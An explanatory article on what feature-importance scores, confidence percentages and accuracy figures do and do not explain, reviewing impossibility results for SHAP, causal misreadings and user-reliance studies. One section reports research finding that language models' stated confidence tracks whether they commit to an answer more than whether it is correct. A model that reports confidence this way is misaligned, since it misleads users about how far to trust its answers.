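Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but weighted sums do not. The theorem covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem therefore does not apply to the yes-or-no features in the original loan formula.

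The proof changes the model's outputs far from the applicant. Suppose a model depends on one feature and its output rises near her value. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal her output minus the baseline average. Changing the outputs for distant values moves that average, so it can produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near her. The same is true of a model whose output falls near her value. The two models can therefore have identical scores, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output rises or falls near her value.

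"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a reader looks at the score and answers "rising" or "falling". Let p be the reader's chance of being right about the least favourable rising model, and q the chance of being right about the least favourable falling one. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A rule for reading the scores has one chance of being right when the true answer is "rising" and another when it is not. No rule can guarantee that these two chances add up to more than 1, which is also the total for tossing a coin (½ + ½) or always answering "rising" (1 + 0).

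#### How much the worst case matters

The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not establish how often people would misjudge the models lenders actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence on this. They proved that for one family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved each tested feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether its score predicted the effect on the output.

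In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. No method did well on images.

Part of the poor result probably comes from the experiment's rule for interpreting the scores, which was that a high score meant raising the feature would raise the output. Suppose each £1,000 of debt adds 2 points to a risk score and the average debt is £10,000. An applicant who owes £7,000 gets an importance score of −6 for debt because she owes £3,000 less than average, but borrowing more would still raise her risk. The rule would get the direction wrong, although a reader who knew the average could work it out in this simple model. However, applicants who are given these scores seldom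 see the averages, so the rule may roughly match how they would interpret them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a cancer study that used Shapley values to assess eligibility criteria for clinical trials. The researchers interpreted values close to zero as showing that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between groups. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, so the theorem does not obviously cover this case. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can improve the result alongside some criteria and worsen it alongside others, and these effects can average out to zero.

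#### Asking the model directly

The same paper proposes defining the question first and then running the model to answer it. To find out what a third card would do, the lender changes the number of cards from 2 to 3 and reads the new output. That one run distinguishes the two lenders in the table, which no analysis of the scores could do.

Broader questions take more runs. A developer may want to know whether a model responds to a feature anywhere within a distance δ of its current value. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. An effect of size ε cannot then appear and vanish at a single point, so it must cover a band of nearby values that random checks can hit. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, n random runs detect the effect with probability

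1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

This approach requires access to the model, which the lender has but the applicant does not. It also shows only the effect of the specific change tested. Knowing that a third card would raise the output is not enough to predict the effect of a fourth, which at the first lender would bring the output down to zero.

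Critics of such theorems object to abandoning methods because they are imperfect. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a machine learning newsletter article, calls this attitude "explainability perfectionism". Its author agrees with many of the criticisms but sees them mostly as guidance for research. This is reasonable for a developer who uses a chart of scores to decide what to investigate next, since a misleading score will waste some time but further checks can expose it. An applicant who closes a credit card because of a score has no further checks to expose the mistake.

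### Features that did not matter to the decision

A score can also be large for a feature that made no difference to the prediction. A bank's review system can illustrate an example with four yes-or-no features from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). The system outputs 1, sending an application for manual review, if the applicant is a new customer and fails exactly one of three identity checks. Otherwise, it outputs 0. One new customer passes all three checks, so her output is 0.

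Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

For this customer, the three passed checks form the only minimal sufficient set. Together they guarantee no review, whether she is new or not. If the result of any one check were unknown, she might have failed it and needed a review. The three checks are therefore relevant, and being a new customer is irrelevant.

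Her Shapley values give a different ranking. The calculation here treats all 16 combinations of the four features as equally common and averages the output over the features whose values are unknown.

| Checks already known to be passed | Average output, customer type unknown | Average output, new customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
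| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row describes a quarter of the possible orders, so the score for being new is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about +0.17. Each passed check gets about −0.12, so the irrelevant feature, being new, has the largest score in absolute terms.

Only the bottom row describes this customer's actual position, and in that row being new makes no difference. The other rows describe situations in which she might still have failed a check. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, but it does not apply here because being new does change the output for other customers.

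A feature that determines the output can also get a score of zero. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with two yes-or-no features. When the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. When the first is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. If both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. But adding it before the second feature raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel out, so its Shapley value is zero. The second feature gets 0.25, even though it is irrelevant when the first is 1.

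#### How common the mismatch is

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 yes-or-no classifiers that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. Each classifier has 16 possible cases. In 61.7% of the classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first in at least one case, as in the review example.

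These percentages count a classifier if even one of its 16 cases is bad, so they are higher than the share of individual cases affected. Across all 1,048,544 cases, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% and ranked first in about 0.16%. Most of the classifiers are also arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones that nobody would train, so the figures do not estimate how often the problem affects real systems. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that, in what it describes as initial experiments, the problem also occurred in publicly available classifiers.

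#### Objections to this definition of relevance

A defender of Shapley values can reply that sufficiency identifies what guarantees this customer's result, while Shapley values measure what separates her result from the average. Compared with the average, being new does count towards a review, but the three passed checks count more strongly against one. Together, the four scores account for her output being 3/16 below average.

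Marques-Silva and Huang anticipated a version of this objection based on the irrelevant feature's score having the opposite sign to the others. They replied that the feature plays no part in producing the prediction or in changing it, so the sign of its score cannot justify the score's size. They also found many cases where relevant and irrelevant features had scores with the same sign. Their reply is convincing if the reader wants to know what determined the prediction, but less so if the reader wants a comparison with the average customer, which is what the method calculates.

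Whether a feature is relevant also depends on what counts as the same prediction. In the original loan example, a late payment is irrelevant to the refusal because low income and high debt together guarantee a score of at least 70. But if the prediction is the exact risk score of 75, all three problems are relevant. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the user set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. That tolerance can change which features are relevant, much as the choice of baseline can change a Shapley value.

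The problem with the scores would remain even if "minimal" meant the smallest number of features instead of a set from which nothing can be removed. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* proves that any feature irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under the alternative.

Relevance is limited too, because it sorts features into two groups without ranking the features within each group. A combination of feature values that almost never occurs can also break a guarantee just as a common one can, so nearly every feature in a large model might turn out to be relevant.

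#### Proposed corrections

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem more narrowly to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value to each group of features before the Shapley formula divides the credit. In SHAP, that value is the model's average output when the features in the group are fixed. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the characteristic function with one modelled on voting games.

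In a voting game, a coalition of voters either wins or loses. Similarly, a group of features can get a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. The results for the examples are much closer to the logical analysis:

| Case | Scores with the voting-style rule |
|---|---|
| Customer who passed all three checks | 1/3 for each check, 0 for being new |
| Two-feature model | 1 for the first feature, 0 for the second |
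| The declined loan applicant | 1/2 each for low income and high debt, 0 for the late payment |

These scores divide responsibility for a guarantee among features, so they no longer show how many points or percentage points a feature added. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that scores under its proposed rules are at least as hard to compute as the original ones, which are already impractical to compute for many models. It also suggests simple changes to the SHAP software that would give the scores some of the desired properties.

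### One ranking for many models

A lender that retrains its model every few months might want a ranking of features that holds for every version. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no such ranking is possible when features are correlated, unless the lender gives something up. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's importance scores do.
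- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features and allows no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the sum of the scores.

Caraker and colleagues assume in their proof that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first ranks higher and another in which the second does. They call this the Rashomon property.

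The two lenders from earlier sections, one counting only debt and the other only income, illustrate the argument. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say debt. A stable ranking must then put debt first for both lenders. But the second lender's model ignores debt, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting income first would be unfaithful to the first lender's model, which ignores income.

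The proof is short and valid, but it assumes that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. From there, it follows almost immediately that no single order can match both. Correlation alone does not guarantee such reversals, and how often real training produces them is an open question. Caraker and colleagues argue that reversals are inevitable when the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves both the data and the range of possible models unchanged. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal. Income and debt are usually not interchangeable, and if one of them predicts repayment much better than the other, it may rank first in nearly every version of the model.

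The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the central theorem with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a given lender's data. Their numerical predictions are less secure. For models built from successive decision trees, their basic formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one will appear in 5.3 times as many of the trees' tests as the other. In their own experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide.

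The preprint also misstates related work. It says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both. This error does not affect the short proof, but it is a reason to treat the paper's wider claims, such as that 68% of 77 public datasets produced unstable rankings, with caution until other researchers have checked them.

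A lender can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of the three properties. It can explain only the model it is using and accept that the ranking may change after retraining. It can publish one fixed ranking that will be wrong about some versions. Or it can allow ties, which Caraker and colleagues prefer. Their method, DASH, trains many models and averages the importance scores, so that interchangeable features end up roughly equal. They report that training 25 or more models reduces reversals to below 1%.

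Debt scores 20 and income 0 at the debt-only lender, and the scores are reversed at the income-only lender, so this averaging would give each factor 10. The averages fairly summarize what models of this kind can learn from the data, but they do not describe either lender's decisions. The theorem does not rule out a faithful explanation of the one model that assessed the declined applicant, and Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model. Their result would matter more to a regulator who wanted to rank the factors behind a lender's decisions over several years.

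### Scores and causes

The most common misreading, which researchers also make in published papers, is to treat a score as a fact about the world. "High debt: +35" describes a difference in a model's output, but readers easily take it to mean that debt makes people fail to repay.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked through more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some claimed that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others ranked features by their importance to the outcome. Ragodos and colleagues give several examples:

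- Park and Kim (2024) claimed that SHAP explanations offer guidance on which smartphone features customers prefer.
- Jiang and colleagues (2024) inferred that customers with large values for a feature with large SHAP scores were more likely to leave a company.
- Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) claimed that their SHAP explanations reveal what drives the satisfaction of hotel guests, and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

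In the hotel example, suppose guests who use the spa are mostly on holiday, and people on holiday give higher ratings whatever they do. Spa use could then have a high importance score because it helps the model predict ratings. A manager who took the score to mean that spa use causes higher ratings might build a larger spa and see no improvement.

To draw such conclusions, a researcher has to infer a pattern in the data from the model, and then infer a cause from that pattern. Either step can fail. Ragodos and colleagues mainly tested the first. They simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew each feature's marginal effect, which is how much the outcome changes with that feature when the others stay the same. They then trained models and compared the SHAP and LIME scores with those effects.

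The scores typically did not match the true effects and often had the wrong sign. The match got worse with more features, and it was poor even when the model predicted well and had all the relevant features, with no correlation between them. For SHAP, the main reason is that the score also depends on how far the feature is from its average, which is why an applicant with £7,000 of debt got a score of −6. Someone exactly at the average gets a score of zero, whatever the effect.

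Dividing each score by that distance improved the match. In the debt example, −6 divided by −3 gives the correct effect of 2 points per £1,000. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME for a single model did not. Ragodos and colleagues concluded that none of these remedies solves the problem, and that researchers should use scores only to propose hypotheses, which they must then test by other means.

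Even a perfect estimate of a marginal effect would not complete the second step. According to the same paper, marginal effects describe a pattern, and they indicate a cause only under further assumptions, such as that the data include every variable that influences both the feature and the outcome. Lenders' data rarely include all such variables. For example, a divorce or an illness may both increase someone's debt and make her miss payments, without appearing in her application.

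#### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that a late payment "mattered" to a loan decision could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | For the declined applicant's late payment | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used it | True: it added 5 points | Change this input alone and see whether the output changes |
| Changing it would change the decision | False: without it she scores 70, still above 40 | Run the model on the changed application and compare the result with the limit |
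| It causes people to fail to repay | The formula cannot show this | Study borrowers, ideally with an experiment |

Scores directly support only the first claim, and only under certain conditions. If a lender calculates Shapley values exactly and fills in absent features without regard to correlation, a nonzero score proves that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some combination of inputs. A score of zero does not prove that the output is independent of the feature, since positive and negative effects can cancel out or the applicant may match the baseline. If the lender uses conditional averages instead, even a feature that the model ignores can receive a nonzero score.

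The second claim depends on the limit of 40 as well as the model, and the scores do not include that limit. Running the model with one entry altered tests only a change to the form. If the applicant paid off her debt by working longer hours, her income would change too, and the test would miss that.

The third claim can be true when the others are false. Low income may well cause missed payments, but the debt-only lender's model ignores income, so a raise that left the applicant's debt unchanged would not alter its decision. The others can also be true when the third is false. Suppose a model raises an applicant's risk score for each recent credit application, because people in financial trouble tend to apply to many lenders. The model uses the number of applications, and an applicant who waited six months might get the loan. But if the trouble, rather than the applications, causes missed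 payments, waiting would lower her risk score without making her more able to repay.

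## What does a confidence percentage or an accuracy figure explain?

A confidence percentage or an accuracy figure helps people judge how far to trust a system's output, but neither explains why the system produced that output. The model predicted with 90% confidence that the declined loan applicant would fail to repay, and that score could be the same whether the model relied on her debt or on a typing error in her application.

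### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system turns out to be right. In symbols, for every confidence level c that the system gives,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

An analyst can check calibration at one confidence level by collecting 100 of the system's predictions made with 80% confidence and counting how many came true. If 80 did, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 60 did, it is overconfident, and if 95 did, it is underconfident. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 4, so a result of 77 or 84 would not be concerning.

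A system can be calibrated without telling cases apart. If 80% of applicants would repay a loan, a model could predict repayment for every applicant with 80% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but a loan officer could not use its predictions to choose between applicants.

An average of 80% can also hide large differences between people. Suppose the 100 predictions concern 75 employees and 25 self-employed applicants.

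| Group | Predictions at 80% confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 75 | 66 | 88% |
| Self-employed | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 80% |

For a self-employed applicant, the prediction is only slightly better than a coin toss. The lender could check calibration separately for each group, but every applicant belongs to many groups, and the groups most like her contain the fewest past cases. The 90% score the lender gave our applicant would be especially hard to check, because the lender never learns whether the people it declines would have repaid.

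### Accuracy when one outcome is rare

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so when one outcome is much more common than the others, accuracy mostly reflects how well a system predicts that outcome. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent. A system that labels every payment "no fraud" is 99% accurate but detects no fraud. A second system flags 380 payments, 80 of them fraudulent. Its accuracy is lower, at 96.8%, even though it detects 80 of the 100 fraudulent payments.

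| | Never flags a payment | Flags 380 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 96.8% |
| Fraudulent payments caught | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest payments flagged | 0 | 300 |
| Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | None flagged | 21% |

The second system is less accurate but much more useful. It catches 80% of frauds (its recall), and 21% of its fraud warnings are right (its precision). Precision matters to a customer whose payment has been flagged, because it means that about four in five people in her position did nothing wrong.

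Precision and recall are easy to confuse. *Why not both?* (2025), which reports an experiment on confidence and explanations, defines recall correctly but illustrates its value with an example of precision, a class whose predictions are right only half the time.

The lender's 85% accuracy has the same weakness. If 15% of borrowers fail to repay, a lender that approved everyone would also be 85% accurate. The figure is also based almost entirely on people the lender approved, since our applicant was the only one of 100 it declined. The model's accuracy would be 85% whether it was wrong about her and right about 85 of the others, or right about her and 84 of the others.

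Accuracy also depends on which cases an analyst includes. *Why not both?* used a model that was 82% accurate on its ordinary test data, but selected cases on which it was 75% accurate so that it would perform about as well as the participants.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Many classifiers calculate a raw score for each possible outcome and convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual formula is

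pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the raw score for outcome i and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. With two outcomes and raw scores of 3 and 1, the first outcome gets 88%. If a developer raises T to 2, it gets 73%. The prediction is the same, and only the stated confidence has changed. Developers often choose T by testing which value gives the best calibration on cases the model has not seen, because the raw conversion does not guarantee it.

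Language models also calculate a probability for each possible next token, but this measures how predictable the token is. If "doctor" and "physician" would both fit a sentence, each might get 50% even though the sentence is true with either word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists two other common sources of confidence scores for language models. One comes from software that asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. If eight of ten answers match, the score might be 80%, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would get 100%.

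The simplest way to get a confidence percentage is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, and this process doesn't ensure that the figure matches the model's past success rate. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers.

A bare "80%" could be a classifier's probability, a rate of agreement or a piece of generated text. A commercial chatbot may offer only the last, because outsiders often cannot see its internal probabilities.

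### Stated confidence and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a language model's stated confidence estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or with one of ten labels. In the second, it received its own answer again and had to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user would see the answer if the model committed and "I don't know" if it abstained. The instructions for the first stage did not mention the second.

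Kumaran then compared how well the confidence ratings predicted correctness and how well they predicted commitment. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For commitment, the comparison is between answers the model committed to and answers it withheld. The difference between the two results is the "decision–truth gap":

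gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

The main tests used Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, all answering without first writing out their reasoning. Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, which gave eight combinations of model and question set. For comparison, Kumaran also calculated a confidence score from the probabilities each model gave to the answer options.

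| Source of the confidence score | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated option probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale excludes one combination in which more than 98% of the ratings were 100. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, and in some combinations hardly at all. It was clearly better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. The option probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

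Stated confidence may be only a weak estimate of correctness, even if it predicts which answers a model commits to much better than it predicts which are correct. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 90%, of which 30 are correct, and another 50 at 60%, of which 20 are correct. If it commits only to the answers rated 90%, its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.6. The gap is 0.4, even though the model only applied a cut-off to a poor estimate.

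Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, but it predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. It might reflect a separate readiness to commit, or errors in the rating that carry over into the later decision. Either way, a user can learn almost nothing from that part of the percentage about whether the answer is right.

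Evidence from inside the models favours the first interpretation. In the two Gemma models, internal activity recorded just after an answer predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain, even though it had not yet received the instruction to choose. Changing this activity in Gemma 4 along a direction associated with stated confidence altered how it decided.

Four models that do write out their reasoning also favored committing to an answer over getting it right, even on very hard questions. Newer and stronger models, or models trained to report calibrated confidence, may behave differently. Stated confidence still had some value in these tests, because the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. A user can reasonably treat a low percentage as a reason to check the answer, but a high one is poor evidence that checking is unnecessary.

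### Decisions with a stated accuracy or confidence

People may ignore an accuracy figure even when they understand it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to judge ten loan applications with advice from an AI system. Participants told that the system was 75% accurate relied on it no more than those given no figure. A third group also read an analogy, such as a comparison with the reliability of a weather forecast. This group's final decisions were right 48% of the time, compared with 54% and 55% in the other two groups.

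The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so participants would have done better if they had always followed it. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill at the task, which no explanation of the 75% figure would fix.

Some studies apply a poor standard by judging people on whether they follow a system about as often as its percentage suggests. Suppose a system is right on about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the user has no other information. A user who always follows it is right 80% of the time. A user who follows it on a random 80% of questions and chooses the opposite answer on the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Users should depart from the advice only when they have reason to think it is wrong.

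A confidence score can help them find those cases because it varies from one prediction to the next. In the *Why not both?* experiment, 112 people guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, the third saw confidence and recall figures, and the fourth saw both plus charts of SHAP scores.

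All three groups that saw confidence scores ended up more accurate than the model, while the prediction-only group did not. The largest improvements mostly came when a participant was unsure and the model was confident. However, the third and fourth groups had been more accurate from the start, and their final answers were not significantly better than their first guesses. The SHAP charts made no clear difference to accuracy, but participants who saw them were better at identifying which features mattered and which changes would alter a prediction, information that the confidence scores had not given them.

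*Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 441 people who were not experts in the task received numerical explanations (such as the system's certainty), verbal explanations, or both. Explanations improved accuracy overall. Numerical explanations helped people notice uncertain cases and errors, although people relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty would suggest. Verbal explanations led people to rely on the system more, including when it was wrong, and combining the two increased blind trust further.

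These results do not show that words are riskier than numbers when both convey the same information. A verbal explanation can offer reasons, which a certainty percentage cannot, so the groups probably received different information as well as different formats. *Teaming with AI* (Papenkordt, 2025), the dissertation that includes the experiment, also cautions that short online studies cannot show how people adapt to a system they use repeatedly.

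#### Clinicians reading breast scans

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone and then with an AI system that was 81% accurate. In later rounds, the system also showed a probability for each diagnosis. A top probability of 90% or more counted as high confidence, and anything below that as low.

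Low confidence scores worked as a useful warning should. Compared with advice that had no confidence score, they reduced trust by 0.16 points on the study's rating scale, reduced agreement by 0.19 points, and made the clinicians take slightly longer. According to the paper's abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase reported in its results was 0.10 points and not statistically significant.

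The abstract also reports that high confidence led to over-reliance and worse diagnoses. The measured fall was small, at 1.5 percentage points, but statistically significant. The table gives a fall of 8.7 points for low confidence and reports it as not significant. Both results can be correct only if the second estimate was about thirty times less precise than the first, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Every clinician also completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The study gives reasonable support for the claim that low scores make clinicians cautious, but much weaker support for the claim that high scores harm their diagnoses.

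### Confidence beside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's reply may contain several claims, some much less certain than others, and a single percentage cannot show which to doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for the whole response, each reasoning step or each word, respectively.

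The software calculated each word's uncertainty from token probabilities and marked uncertain words in red. If a word consisted of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the software would take their geometric mean, 60%, and display an uncertainty of 40%. People who saw the word display agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. The displays for reasoning steps and whole responses did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Those who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links.

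None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The study cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the word scores came from token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The displays also looked different, with coloured words, a diagram or a bar. The drop in checking is still a concern, because people seem to have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for looking things up.

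An interviewee in another study explained why someone might do this. For *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 discussed possible ways to display confidence. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Others interpreted a percentage in several different ways:

- the probability that the response was correct
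- the share of the response that was accurate
- the share of the response that came from the cited source

Some interviewees switched between these meanings during the conversation. If a response gives ten facts about a medicine, "90%" in the first sense means the whole response is probably right, while in the second sense it means one of the ten facts is wrong.

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's response to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Some responses came with an indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or source information, and others had none. Confidence and source indicators both had small effects on how people initially rated the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. Several of the researchers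 worked at Meta, which makes chatbots, though the findings give little support to confidence displays as a solution.

### When calibrated confidence misleads an expert

Even a perfectly calibrated AI system can keep an expert from making the best decisions. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) traces this problem to how the system's confidence relates to the expert's. Confidence here means the estimated probability of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay a loan.

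Suppose a loan officer and a model both give late payments too much weight. The officer worries only about applicants with late payments. The table shows what would happen if the lender lent to all 200 applicants.

| Model's stated risk | Officer worried? | Applicants | Would fail to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| 60% | No | 50 | 40 |
| 60% | Yes | 50 | 20 |

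The model is calibrated, because 40 of the 100 applicants with a stated risk of 40% would fail to repay, as would 60 of the 100 at 60%. But at each level, the applicants without a late payment, who don't worry the officer, are riskier than the others. They reached the same stated risk without a late payment, so their other problems must be more serious.

The best policy would decline the applicants who don't worry the officer and approve those who do. It would be correct for 140 of the 200 applicants, or 70%. An officer is unlikely to find this policy, because she will naturally treat both her own worry and a higher stated risk as reasons to decline. If she does that consistently, her best option is to ignore her own view and decline everyone whose stated risk is 60%, which would be correct for 120 applicants, or 60%.

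Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [ P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′) ], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, A is the system's confidence in it and H is the expert's. The formula gives the largest amount by which the outcome is more frequent in one group of cases than in another, although neither the system nor the expert is more confident in it there. In the example, the error is 0.4 because, at a stated risk of 40%, 60% of the applicants who don't worry the officer would fail to repay, compared with 20% of those who do. According to the paper, the possible loss from this kind of misalignment is proportional to the error.

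The argument depends on "rational" meaning that the expert trusts predictions more when their confidence is higher. An officer who had seen the table could reverse her judgement and reach 70%, but in practice she would need a lot of feedback to discover the pattern.

#### Testing the argument with a card game

The same researchers tested the effect of alignment in an online game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI confidence score and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. The alignment error was 0.20 in the least aligned group and 0.10 and 0.06 in two others.

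When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups had seen different samples of cards, which could have affected how they used the advice. The researchers compared people whose first guesses were equally good, which only partly accounts for this difference.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate the AI's confidence separately for different levels of the human's confidence. In the loan example, the system would change a 40% to 60% when the officer was not worried and to 20% when she was. It would change a 60% to 80% when she was not worried and to 40% when she was. She could then decline everyone above 50% and make the right decision for 70% of applicants.

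A fourth group in the card game saw cards selected in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with scores adjusted in this way using data from 302 other players. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people chose the best colour only about 2 percentage points more often. This is the fairest test of the remedy because the cards were comparable, and it shows a much smaller benefit than the other comparisons. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if more data allow a finer adjustment.

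To try this, a lender would have to record each officer's view before showing her the model's score, then wait to see which borrowers repaid. It would also have to lend to some applicants it would normally decline, to see whether they repaid.

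## How do people without AI training read the scores?

People without AI training can usually pick out the facts in a feature importance chart, but most of them draw conclusions that the chart does not support. They also tend to overestimate how well they understand the model. Understanding a score is separate from trusting it. A loan applicant may understand a score and doubt it, or believe one that she has misread.

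### What an explanation contains and what it leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about models that predicted a person's risk of disease, and each saw four kinds of explanation:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall
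- a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction would change if two features changed and the rest stayed the same
- a counterfactual, which gave the glucose level and body mass index that would have produced a low-risk prediction
- the model architecture, which was either a decision tree or a formula with a table of its coefficients

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement, for example that glucose was the most important feature. The second concerned something the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". With the importance chart, one such statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how important each feature was but not the direction of its effect.

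| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

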